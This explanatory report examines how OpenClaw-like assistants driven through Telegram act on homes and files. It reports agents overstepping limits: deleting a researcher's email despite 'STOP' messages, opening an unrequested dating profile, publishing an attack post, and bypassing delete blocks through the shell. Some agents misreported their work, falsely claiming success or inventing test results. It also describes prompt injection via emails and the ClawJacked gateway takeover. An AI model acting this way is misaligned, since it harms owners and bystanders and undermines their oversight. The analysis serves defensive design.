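# Reliability and Assurance of Personal AI Assistants That Control Devices Through Messaging Apps

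## How a chat message becomes an action on a device

A personal AI assistant that controls devices is a program that runs on its owner's computer, takes instructions through a messaging app such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and acts on the owner's files, accounts and household equipment. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, works out what to do, and other software then does it. Below, "assistant" means the model, the software around it, and every account and device they can reach.

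The best-known example in 2026 is OpenClaw, which is free and open-source. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By early January it was called Clawdbot. In the last week of that month he renamed it Moltbot, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and three days later he renamed it OpenClaw. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take over the project. The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, with easier installation and a new interface. The project had 247,000 stars in early March on GitHub, which hosts its code, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure above 330,000. A star is a bookmark, so these numbers measure interest in the project, not how many people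 have connected it to devices in their homes.

### One request, from Telegram to the front door

Suppose an owner at work writes to her assistant on Telegram: "Let the plumber in at three and lock up when he leaves." OpenClaw handles this message in a fairly long series of steps, and several of them can go wrong. Most of what follows comes from the project's own documentation, which is good evidence of how the software should behave but weak evidence of how often it behaves that way.

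The message travels from her phone to Telegram's servers, then to the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the computer at home. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single gateway holds the connections to all the messaging apps (called channels), the owner's control screens, and any other machines that take part.

Before the model sees any text, the gateway checks who sent it. OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes a policy under which an unknown sender receives an eight-character code, valid for an hour, and the gateway doesn't process the message until the owner approves that sender. Most channels use this policy by default, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, while group chats use an allowlist (a list of permitted senders or groups). A few workplace channels trust every member of the workspace. The check identifies the Telegram account a message came from but not the person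 holding the phone, so a teenager using his mother's unlocked phone passes. If nobody has owner rights yet, the first person approved from the command line automatically receives them, including the power to change the configuration and approve commands, so someone who tests the system by approving a friend first unintentionally gives the friend those powers.

Next the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will work from. The model itself retains nothing from earlier calls, so the context includes the conversation so far. It also includes standing instructions. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists their parts as a base prompt, a description of the available skills, files from the owner's workspace, and any settings for the run. The workspace files are the assistant's persistent files, which it reloads in every session. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists several, including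 AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for persona and boundaries, USER.md for facts about the owner, and MEMORY.md for long-term notes.

A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that the assistant uses for one task. In this household, a skill might contain instructions for sending commands to the door lock. To save space, the context at first holds only each skill's name, description and location on disk, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains.

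All of this is text, which only guides the model. An owner can write "never unlock the door after dark" in AGENTS.md, and the model may comply every time, but nothing outside the model enforces the rule. According to OpenClaw, the tools section of that file does not control which tools exist. A permission policy, which is a set of rules that software enforces from outside the model, is separate from these instructions.

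The model now responds with either a reply in words or a tool call, a structured request that software carries out, such as running a command or unlocking a door. It can misread the owner's request at this point. "Three" may mean three o'clock in the time zone of an owner who is travelling, and "lock up" may mean the front door or the whole house. The request also can't be carried out all at once. The assistant has to schedule a task for three, unlock the door at that time, and later detect that the plumber has left, from a door sensor, a camera or another message. OpenClaw has a scheduler for the timed part, but the owner hasn't said how to detect the departure. If the model guesses, for example by allowing an hour, it may lock the plumber out while he is fetching a wrench from his van.

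Before a tool call runs, OpenClaw validates it against a schema, a formal description of the fields the tool needs and the type of value each one takes. Validation catches a missing field or a number in the wrong format, but not the wrong device. If a home has locks named "Front door" and "Front door, rental flat", a call that names the second passes validation even if the user meant the first. Additional software can also inspect the call at this point and block it, and a block is final even if a later check passes. Permission rules can run at this point too, as can confirmation steps, which hold an action until a person approves it.

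The assistant may run a command on the gateway's own computer or on a node, which is another machine or phone paired to the gateway. OpenClaw's *Nodes* lists Macs, phones, watches and machines without a screen as examples, and through them the assistant can use functions such as the camera, notifications and system commands. Chat messages arrive at the gateway, never at a node. A command for a lock will more likely pass to a home-automation hub, a box or program that exchanges signals with household devices. Home Assistant is a common one.

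A command can be sent but not carried out. The hub may accept it while the lock's battery is flat, or the bolt may hit a door that isn't quite shut. By default, a program waiting for the outcome of a request to OpenClaw gets a "timeout" after 30 seconds, but the work continues, so the command may still be carried out. To make repeats safe, the gateway requires a unique label on requests that have effects and stores those labels for a short while so that it can discard duplicates. This covers only requests to the gateway, and whether a hub treats a second "unlock" as a repeat depends on the hub.

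If the owner writes "wait, not today" during a run, OpenClaw by default adds the message to that run at the next break. It lets tools that are already running finish, but it may skip calls in the same series that haven't started. The model sees the correction before its next step, though the bolt may already have moved by then.

In the last step, the model writes a reply to the owner, which can falsely report success. OpenClaw has a fallback warning for failed tools, but it appears only when the run ends in a failure and the owner would otherwise receive no reply. No setting changes this. If the lock command fails and the model writes "All locked up", the owner gets that message and no warning. There is a case for this design, since a model often works around a failed step and an alert about each one would soon become noise. The gateway keeps the result codes in an audit log, but the owner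 has to look there to find them. A verbose mode can also add summaries of tool use to the replies if the owner has switched it on beforehand.

### Lost instructions and planted ones

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches the limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a process called context compaction. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the built-in version starts when the conversation fills about three quarters of the model's capacity, or somewhat earlier on small models. It keeps recent messages word for word, leaves the full history on disk, and by default checks the summary for pending requests and exact identifiers. If the summary keeps failing that check, the software stores the best one it has and warns the owner. The documentation calls this fallback "deliberately lossy", since a pending request may be missing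 from the text the model receives. If summarising times out during an automatic compaction and no earlier summary is usable, the software removes the older messages without a new summary and puts no notice in the chat. An instruction like "Lock up when he leaves" is at risk because hours of other messages may follow it before he leaves. It will survive if the assistant has turned it into a scheduled job, but if it exists only in the conversation, it depends on the summary. When OpenClaw began deleting one owner's inbox in February 2026, she blamed the loss of an instruction during compaction.

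Prompt injection causes the opposite problem, in which the model mistakes text in a message, web page or file for an instruction from its owner. Wang and colleagues describe the indirect form, in which an attacker hides commands in material that the assistant reads as part of a legitimate task. In their example, the assistant is asked to summarise a page that contains hidden text telling it to disclose what it knows. Similarly, the plumber's firm might confirm the appointment by email, and someone might have added a line asking that the side door be left open too. The gateway's check of the sender would not catch this, because the owner did send the request that led the assistant to open the email. Wang and colleagues add that such text can end up in long-term memory and keep influencing later sessions after the original source has disappeared.

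### What is local about a local assistant

People often describe these assistants as local, which is true of the gateway. In a normal installation, it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. But according to freeCodeCamp, the assembled context goes to the chosen model provider in an ordinary request over the internet. The providers that Wang and colleagues name include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The request contains the conversation, the persistent files and whatever the tools have returned, so it would include an alarm code stored in USER.md.

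Relying on remote servers reduces reliability as well as privacy. An owner standing a metre from her door may need Telegram's servers, her internet connection and a distant data centre all to be working before the assistant can open it. If a cloud model sends nothing for 120 seconds, OpenClaw by default gives up on the request, and it can then try another model if the owner has configured one. OpenClaw also supports models that run on the owner's hardware, which keeps traffic to and from the model at home, though the chat messages still pass through the messaging company.

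### Other assistants of the same kind

NanoClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw aimed at companies, runs its agents inside containers. A container is a type of sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and devices a command can reach. OpenClaw also has a sandbox, but version 2.0 does not turn it on by default.

Device makers have started with the hardware and added the assistant to it. SwitchBot (2026), which makes smart-home equipment, announced its AI Hub on 9 February as "the world's first local home AI agent supporting OpenClaw", with control through everyday chat apps. The hub cost $259.99 at launch, according to T3's *SwitchBot's new smart home hub will bring AI automation*, and OpenClaw support was to follow in a software update by the end of that month. SwitchBot now advertises the product as "Just click and go". The hub uses connected cameras to interpret what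 is happening in the home, runs automations on the device itself and can host Home Assistant. Because a single box can combine the cameras, the automation hub and the assistant, a message passes through fewer steps before it reaches a lock, but one program also has access to more of the house.

On 31 August, LG Electronics (2026) presented ThinQ Claw, a text-chat agent for its connected appliances. LG describes it as "Built on the concept of OpenClaw", which does not make clear whether the two share any code. The agent is meant to prepare kitchen appliances before guests come, adjust the air before the owner gets home, work with calendars and remember likes and dislikes. It connects to devices and services with the user's approval (Financial News, 2026). In September, LG was testing it through Telegram and KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app (Edaily, 2026), and planned to introduce the service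 within the year (Im, 2026). LG's release gives no figure for how often ThinQ Claw handles requests correctly.

### Reliability and assurance

That missing figure would measure reliability, which is how often an assistant does the right thing. Assurance is the justification for believing that it will. An assistant that has opened the right door every Tuesday for a month may be very reliable, but its owner has little assurance if, during that month, no stranger messaged it, no conversation grew long enough for compaction and no bolt jammed. A software rule that refuses every unlock command between midnight and six gives strong assurance that the assistant won't unlock the door during those hours, provided the rule works and every unlock command has to pass through it. The rule gives no assurance that the model understood "three".

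Several kinds of evidence help in assessing how reliable these assistants are. Incident reports describe failures that real owners experienced, but usually don't count the requests that succeeded. Field surveys can show how people have configured their installations. Design documents and code show what a safeguard should do, while user experiments and interviews show whether owners read a confirmation request before they tap "approve". To measure how often assistants fail, researchers give live assistants tasks or attack them under controlled conditions. Simulators and household test beds extend these tests to devices, and in fault tests researchers break something on purpose to see how the system recovers. Researchers can also use a run of successful trials to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. For example, if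 no lock bolt jammed during a month of trials, the results don't show how the system would handle a jammed bolt.

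## What has gone wrong in use: incident reports and field surveys

The best-known failure of such an assistant occurred in February 2026, when Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to go through her email inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

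### The inbox deletion

Nearly everything known about the case comes from Yue's own posts on X. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied two of them to his blog and described her screenshot. Yue said that the same instruction had been working well on a small "toy" inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, during which the assistant lost the instruction to wait.

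This is plausible because every email the assistant reads goes into the same limited context as the owner's instructions. The request to wait was a few words long, and a lot of mail came after it. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue already had the assistant archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check this inbox too. Her request to hold off was therefore an exception to a larger task, and a summary that kept the task but dropped the exception would produce roughly what she saw. If her explanation is right, a hundred more successful runs on the toy inbox would not have revealed the danger, because that inbox never filled the model's context.

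The screenshot shows Yue asking the assistant at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop and do nothing at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the assistant kept issuing commands. One included a comment describing a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and another comment described a plan to keep looping until all the old mail was gone. Tom's Hardware reports that readers later told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but none of the messages Willison describes consists of that word alone.

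How much mail she lost is unclear. Yue gave no number in the posts that Willison copied. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a machine-written summary, puts the loss at hundreds, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that thousands of messages vanished as she watched. Gizmodo reported that the assistant deleted her entire inbox. Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) reports that by early March a speaker was repeating that version on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's annual meeting. The commands in the screenshot don't fit any of these totals particularly well, because they target old mail outside a keep list, which could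 be a large part of an inbox but isn't all of it.

The reported dates also vary. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* reproduces Yue's post with the date Monday 23 February, while Futurism's *Safety Last* places it on the Sunday. Both may be right, because a post sent on Sunday evening in California is dated Monday in London. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, published on an anonymously run site, gives 20 February and cites Willison for that date, but Willison's page is dated 23 February.

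More usefully, the same site notes that neither the session logs nor any analysis by OpenClaw's developers is public. Yue's diagnosis of compaction is plausible, and she is well qualified to make it, but no outsider has been able to check it, and there is at least one other possible explanation. According to CoClaw's summary of the later press coverage, Yue said she had also encouraged the assistant to be proactive, which may have conflicted with her request to wait. If she put that encouragement in a persistent file, it would also have survived compaction, unlike the request to wait, which existed only in the chat. The two explanations are compatible and point to the same weakness, which is that only text addressed to the model was there to stop the assistant from running the delete command.

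Afterwards the assistant told Yue that she had a "right to be upset" and promised to save her request as a permanent rule. It put the rule in MEMORY.md, according to Tom's Hardware. That would protect the rule from compaction, though the model could still fail to follow it.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", and many commentators agreed. I am less inclined to blame carelessness, because she tried the workflow on a small inbox before the real one and explicitly told the assistant to wait, which is more than many owners will do.

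### Going beyond the request

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his OpenClaw assistant to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "and other platforms". The assistant created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening candidates. Luo told the news agency AFP, in a report published in The Star as *Hot bots* (2026), that he was looking for love but hadn't directed the assistant to look for it, and that the profile did not show who he really was. The assistant had found him no matches at the time of the report.

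The phrase "other platforms" can include a dating site if read literally enough. No instruction was lost in this case, and no software failed. Most people would have asked before creating a dating profile, because it makes claims about a person to strangers in a way that an account on a forum for bots does not. A sender check and schema validation would both have passed this request, but a confirmation step for opening any new account in the owner's name would have caught it.

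AFP also found a popular MoltMatch profile that used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, who had no AI agent and used no dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account containing her pictures. If so, a human impostor harmed Chong and the agent did what its operator wanted, so her case is not a second instance of the same failure.

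Who did what is much harder to establish in a case that began on GitHub the same month. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library that Scott Shambaugh helps maintain. On 12 February, Willison (2026) described the submission as clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed it, and the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The post, quoted by 404 Media, claimed that he had rejected the code because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome, and accused him of "gatekeeping".

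The agent went by MJ Rathbun. Its operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh published the statement with his own analysis, which the AI Incident Database reprinted as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies. Scheduled jobs had it find projects, submit code and answer comments, and the operator had also told it to blog frequently. When it reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

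The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it, "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

The operator also released the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not be intimidated by humans or AI. The file contained no instruction to harm anybody and, as Shambaugh observes, none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get models past their safety training.

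Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a person wrote it all. To support the first view, he cites 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too fast for a person to have researched and written them. The operator's statement also has curly apostrophes, as a word processor would produce, while the agent's posts have straight ones. The case for the agent acting alone is weaker because the operator is anonymous and could have messaged it at any point, and because the only activity records come from GitHub. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within a couple of hours of the story spreading. This would supply a motive for staging the story, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists are a more likely explanation.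 404 Media was wary of such stories in general, pointing to how much obviously human activity on Moltbook passes for AI behaviour.

These odds are one careful man's judgement about an attack on himself, and they cannot be tested. The origin of the persona is also uncertain. OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md contains text inviting the agent to revise the file, and the operator could not say when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added. The operator may have added them, or the agent may have done so after spending time on Moltbook. A dated record of edits to the file would at least have settled where the lines came from.

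Part of the lesson for assistant designers is the same under any of the more likely accounts of the incident. Running the agent on an isolated machine protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent had permission to publish posts and comment on GitHub.

### 290 reports of damaged files

Researchers need a collection of incidents to see which failures recur, and the most careful one so far concerns damage to files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gathered 290 public reports of misused file access, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most involve coding agents, programs such as Claude Code and Codex that write and run software on a programmer's machine. Users posted 205 of the reports as issues on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database.

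The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They sorted the remaining 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated exploits, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They read 100 reports by hand to define labels for causes and consequences. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest, and refined the definitions as they went. This is a reasonable way to process messy reports, but it is less strict than having several people label every report independently, and the 100 reports used to check the agent had also been used to define the labels.

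One report can have several causes. The model contributed to 168 of the 290, the surrounding software to 218 and the user to 105.

| Where the cause lay | Cause | Reports | What it looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong action | 130 | Asked to archive files it couldn't categorise, an agent deleted years of teaching materials |
| Model | Instruction not followed | 56 | An agent ran a command that the project's rules prohibited and destroyed three days of work |
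| Model | Prompt injection | 21 | Text on a web page led an agent to leak passwords |
| Surrounding software | Failed safeguard | 147 | An agent that could not delete through its file tool deleted through a command line |
| Surrounding software | Rigid policy | 130 | A user switched off delete protection for a clean-up, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
| User | Automatic approval | 80 | The user let the agent run without asking, to avoid hundreds of requests in a session |
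| User | Uninformative request | 31 | An ordinary-looking command ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see |

Wrong actions were by far the largest group of failures attributed to the model. In 76 reports, the model pursued a different goal from the user's. In 50, it had the right goal but did more than the goal required, as when an agent searched a whole home directory for a file belonging to one project. In another 27, it used a tool incorrectly. In one of these, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, which "~" also stands for.

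The reports of ignored instructions bear directly on Yue's case. In 28 of them, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context when the software compacted, or summarised, a long session. One user had restricted what an agent could do to a project's version history, the stored sequence of earlier states of the code. After compaction, the agent rewrote the history without permission. Zhong and colleagues separate these from 38 reports in which the model disregarded an instruction that was still in its context, although some reports fall into both groups. A better model might disregard fewer of the instructions in its context, but it still could not follow those lost in compaction.

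So compaction is a recurring cause of trouble, which makes Yue's explanation more credible but doesn't confirm it. The 28 reports are about a tenth of the collection, so an owner who completely solved the compaction problem would still face most of the other problems.

The higher count for the surrounding software, 218 against 168 for the model, does not show that the software is more to blame. The collection comes mainly from GitHub issues, where users tell developers about software faults, so it naturally contains many of them. Some of the 83 weaknesses are complaints that the program asked for permission too often, or requests for clearer warnings. The examples do support the narrower conclusion that a safeguard which checks the wording of a command is easy to get round. An agent barred from one delete command can use another, or write a short program with the same effect, and in these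 reports agents often did so in the ordinary course of finishing a task.

The researchers assessed consequences only for the 207 incidents and exploits. Where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of cases were unrecoverable (23% with total data loss and 17% with partial loss), 29% took substantial effort to repair, such as restoring from backups, and 31% were easy to repair. These percentages cover only harmful cases that somebody thought worth reporting. People who got their files back with one command have less reason to post about it publicly, so 40% may well overstate how often damage is permanent.

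Where the reports recorded how agents behaved after causing harm, 68% continued as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps that could not work. Only 21% acknowledged the harm and apologised. An owner therefore cannot rely on chat replies to reveal harm, and a reply of "All done" is weak evidence that a task went well.

#### From coding agents to household assistants

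A coding agent and OpenClaw work in much the same way. In both, a model issues commands that run with the owner's privileges, and long sessions go through compaction. Several of the reports could easily have come from a household. One agent tried to copy documents stored in Apple's iCloud, but copied only the empty placeholders for files not yet downloaded, and then deleted the originals. The user lost 110 legal documents. Given how similar the systems are, I see no reason why a messaging assistant asked to tidy a folder could not make the same mistake.

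The percentages may not carry over to personal assistants. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that recorded when they became aware of it. A programmer watching an agent work is more likely to do so than an owner who sent a message from a train and put the phone away. Programmers also tend to keep their work under version control, which accounts for some of the easy recoveries, while family photographs and tax records rarely have that protection.

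The study also covers only the file system. Zhong and colleagues responded to their findings by building YoloFS, an experimental tool that restores files. Yue's mail was stored on an email service, so a tool like this running on the Mac mini would not have recovered it by itself. It also would not retract a message to a stranger or relock a door before someone walked through it.

### Ways in for outsiders

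So far, most of the problems have started with a task the owner set. An attacker can also target the gateway. By default it accepts only local connections. An owner who wants to reach it from another computer can remove that limit, but a mistake in doing so may leave the gateway open to anyone on the internet.

Security researchers can look for such gateways by sending requests to many internet addresses and counting the replies that look like OpenClaw. The totals are hard to compare. One organisation may publish a count for a single day and another a count for a whole month, and a home connection whose address changes weekly can appear four times in the monthly count. The project has changed its name more than once, so a scanner that recognises only the newest name may miss older installations. Some replies will come from decoys that other researchers have set up to attract attackers.

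The definition of "exposed" matters even more. A count of gateways that answer a request includes both those that then demand a password and those that let anyone in. Neither this total nor the number of open gateways shows how many owners' systems attackers have broken into. A useful survey would therefore give its date, how it identified gateways, and how many required no credentials, and would report known vulnerable versions separately from confirmed break-ins.

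Scans also miss every gateway that is reachable only from its own computer, and those were at risk too. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, describes a flaw that let any website take over a gateway on a visitor's computer if the attacker could guess the gateway's password. Oasis named the flaw ClawJacked (The Hacker News, 2026). The owner only had to visit the page, without installing anything or clicking on anything in it.

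OpenClaw had trusted connections from the same computer. That makes sense for its own control panel and companion apps, but a web page open in the owner's browser also runs on that computer and can open certain kinds of connection to local programs. The gateway did not limit password guesses from local connections or log the failures, and it approved new devices that connected locally without asking the owner. In the company's laboratory, a page made hundreds of guesses a second, fast enough to get through a list of common passwords almost instantly. A long random token, which OpenClaw also supports, would have been far harder to guess.

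Once in, the attacker could give the assistant instructions, read its logs and see every paired node. For a household, this would mean that a stranger could use a web page to instruct the assistant as if they were its owner. Checks on Telegram senders wouldn't have helped, because the attacker didn't come through Telegram.

Oasis demonstrated the whole sequence on its own equipment and does not report any real victims. It sells software for controlling what agents can access, so it has an interest in the subject seeming urgent, but OpenClaw's own team rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix within 24 hours. According to Oasis, the fix is in version 2026.2.25 and later. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a similar, earlier flaw, found by the firm DepthFirst in late January, that let a malicious site steal the token that grants access to the gateway.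 The project fixed that one in version 2026.1.29, but an owner who installed the January fix and then stopped updating was still vulnerable to ClawJacked.

Attackers can also get in through malicious skills, which the owner has to install. Oasis writes that in February researchers found more than 1,000 of them on ClawHub, OpenClaw's community marketplace. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools and productivity add-ons but installed programs that steal passwords or leave a backdoor into the machine. Techzine notes that ClawJacked, by contrast, affected standard installations with no added skills.

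The figure of 1,000 is difficult to use because Oasis takes it from other people's work without naming the organisation that did the count or its method. Such counts rise as attackers upload more packages and may fall when a marketplace removes them, so the date matters. They also depend on whether a survey includes careless skills, such as one that leaves a password in a readable file, or only skills that are clearly malicious, such as one that steals passwords. A single attacker can also upload the same program under hundreds of names, which inflates the count without adding many distinct threats.

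The count of malicious skills shows that a listing on ClawHub did not guarantee safety in February 2026, which is reason enough to treat installing a skill as a decision about access to the whole machine. It does not show how many people installed those skills or what happened to the people who did, which an owner deciding whether to install a skill would also want to know. One popular malicious calendar tool would do more damage than a thousand malicious packages that nobody downloaded.

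### The missing number of uneventful days

None of this evidence gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many actions went well or what share of incidents becomes public. Even the 158 confirmed incidents in the file study are compatible with very different rates. Suppose a million people each ran one session a week for a year, making 52 million sessions. The 158 incidents would come to about three per million sessions. If only one incident in a hundred becomes public, the real rate is about 300 per million, or 0.03%. If only one in ten thousand does, the rate is about 3%, and an owner running one session a week would average more than one incident a year.

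Publicity skews the sample further. Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed, and her job drew much of that attention. If the same deletion had happened in a dentist's inbox, the dentist might only have complained to a friend. Failures that owners never notice, such as a leaked password, are even less likely to be reported.

For the same reason, the collection can't be used to rank products. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports and GitHub Copilot for 28. That could mean Claude Code is more dangerous, more people let it work unattended, or its users file more public complaints. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need a count of everything each program attempted, including the successes. For OpenClaw, they could recruit a sample of owners, record every action their assistants took over several months, and check what happened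 on the device rather than relying only on the assistant's replies.

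## Permissions: what design documents and code reviews show

When Summer Yue's assistant started on her inbox, the only safeguard on the delete command was a sentence in the chat. Compaction can drop a rule in the conversation, and a planted email can contradict it. A permission policy instead uses a software check that runs after the model has produced a tool call. The check compares a few fields, such as the tool's name, the device and the time, with a stored rule, and returns the same result whatever the conversation contained.

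OpenClaw also distinguishes instructions in the prompt from enforcement. It calls the instructions "soft guidance" and relies on tool policy, command approvals, sandboxing and channel allowlists for enforcement. It advises owners to decide first who can talk to the assistant, then where it can act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model.

Enforced rules are also limited, because they cover only the requests that pass through the check and can use only the information in those requests. "No unlocking after dark" is easy to enforce, but "no unlocking for anyone who seems to be in a hurry" requires a judgement that only the model or a person can make.

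OpenClaw applies its checks in four layers:

| Layer | What it decides | OpenClaw's default | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender check | Whose messages start a run | Unknown senders need the owner's approval | Instructions hidden in emails and web pages |
| Tool policy | Which tools the session has | The command tool is available | What a permitted tool does |
| Place of execution | Sandbox, gateway computer or node | Sandbox off, so commands run on the gateway computer | Damage within the chosen place |
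| Command rules | Which programs and arguments may run | Every command, without asking | Effects hidden inside a permitted program |

### Who may message the assistant

The gateway can apply one of four policies to direct messages. With pairing, the owner approves each unknown sender with a code. With an allowlist, the gateway blocks unknown senders and offers them no code. The "open" policy admits everyone, and "disabled" ignores all direct messages. An allowlist of one or two people suits an assistant that can open doors, because the owner can't approve a stranger's code by mistake.

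In a group chat, the gateway first checks its lists of permitted groups and senders, and then whether the message mentions the assistant. Replying to one of the assistant's messages counts as a mention, but it doesn't let an unlisted sender bypass the lists.

These lists control who can start a run, and a separate setting controls whose text the model receives. By default, if the owner replies to a neighbour's message in a group, the model also receives the quoted message, even though the neighbour isn't allowed to instruct the assistant. The owner can restrict quoted text to permitted senders.

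OpenClaw warns that everyone who can message an assistant shares its authority over tools. One exception is that only an owner can use the scheduler from a chat. In the plumber's case, if the owner has approved her teenage son as an ordinary sender, he can't schedule the front door to unlock at three, but the sender check doesn't stop him from asking the assistant to unlock it now.

A sender check is also only as reliable as the identifier it compares. GitLab's database of security advisories lists a fault in which OpenClaw's Telegram allowlist could match senders by username. Telegram users can change their usernames and others can take them over, whereas the numeric account number stays the same. In another fault, a person approved for direct messages on iMessage could also pass the check for a group where the owner had not listed them.

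### Which tools the session has

The owner starts with a tool profile, which is a basic list of permitted tools, and adds lists of tools to allow or deny. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, denying a tool always overrides allowing it, and if the allow list has any entries, the software blocks every tool not on it. A chat command cannot restore a denied tool.

The policy allows or denies tools by name and does not check what a command does once the command tool has started. An owner who denies the tools for writing and editing files but leaves the command tool available has not made the assistant read-only, because ordinary commands can also write files. Zhong and colleagues found this failure among real users, in reports of agents that could not delete files through a file tool and deleted them through the command line instead.

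The safest arrangement for a household assistant is probably a few narrow tools and no tool for running arbitrary commands. A tool that can only switch lights cannot delete photographs, even if the model badly misinterprets the request. This restriction makes the assistant much less capable, since OpenClaw runs arbitrary commands to do jobs for which nobody has written a tool.

Owners can also split the work between agents. OpenClaw suggests using a "reader" agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, to summarise emails and web pages for the main agent. If a page contains a planted instruction to open the side door, the reader cannot open it. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the summary can still include the instruction and the main agent is able to open the door.

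Two settings in the October documentation widen what the assistant can do without adding a new tool. The first controls where the assistant can send messages. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, an assistant with the messaging tool can by default send to other conversations and other apps, and an upgrade applies this default if the owner has not set the option. A run that starts in a web chat can therefore end with a message on Discord.

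The second concerns changes to the assistant's own configuration. In July, a chat agent could directly change only a short list of low-risk settings, and its configuration tool blocked changes to the rules for running commands. By October, OpenClaw had removed the tool's ability to write configuration directly. An agent now requests persistent changes through a separate process, which applies the permissions of the current run. In a restricted run, a person has to approve the change. Under full access, which can be the default, permitted changes go through without a prompt. Other tool and sandbox restrictions still apply, but a policy gives much less assurance if the model it restricts can get it changed without a person's approval. An owner who relies on a restriction can test it by asking the assistant to remove it.

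### Where a command runs

OpenClaw can run a command in a sandbox, on the gateway computer or on a node. The sandbox is off by default, but it can be turned on for every session or for every session except the owner's main one. If the sandbox is off and the owner leaves the location on automatic, the command runs on the gateway computer. If the configuration explicitly requires a sandbox and none is available, the command does not run.

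The sandbox is fairly strict once the owner turns it on. OpenClaw's *Docker backend* describes the usual version, which uses a program called Docker to run commands in a container. By default, the container has no network connection, cannot change its own system files and lacks the special privileges that Linux can grant to a program. Commands inside it cannot access the agent's main workspace unless the owner shares it.

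The sandbox protects files on the gateway computer much better than it protects a front door. A command in a container with no network cannot reach the home-automation hub, so requests to the lock need another route. The owner can give the container a network connection, which also creates a way to send out stolen data, or provide a separate lock tool that runs outside the container. In both cases the sandbox no longer controls whether the door opens, so the system needs a rule about the lock.

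OpenClaw also has an "elevated" mode that runs commands outside the sandbox. It grants no extra tools, and the owner can limit who may use it. Leaving it available to everyone who can message the assistant would undo much of the sandbox's protection.

The owner approves the pairing of a node once, and that approval does not cause the software to ask about each later command.

### Which programs and arguments may run

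The last layer of permissions applies to individual commands. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes three basic levels: deny every command, allow only listed programs, or allow everything (called "full"). A second setting determines whether the software asks a person always, only for commands not on the list, or never. OpenClaw's standard configuration for a single trusted owner is "full" and "never", so many of the mechanisms described below have no effect until the owner changes those settings.

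Each command is subject to two sets of rules, one in OpenClaw's configuration and one in an approvals file on the machine that will run the command. The software applies the stricter value for each setting. For example, if the configuration allows everything without asking, but the file on a Mac allows only listed programs and asks about the rest, the Mac will still ask before running an unlisted program. It would do the same if the two sets of rules were swapped. If the file leaves a setting blank, the configuration's value applies, so an empty file adds no protection.

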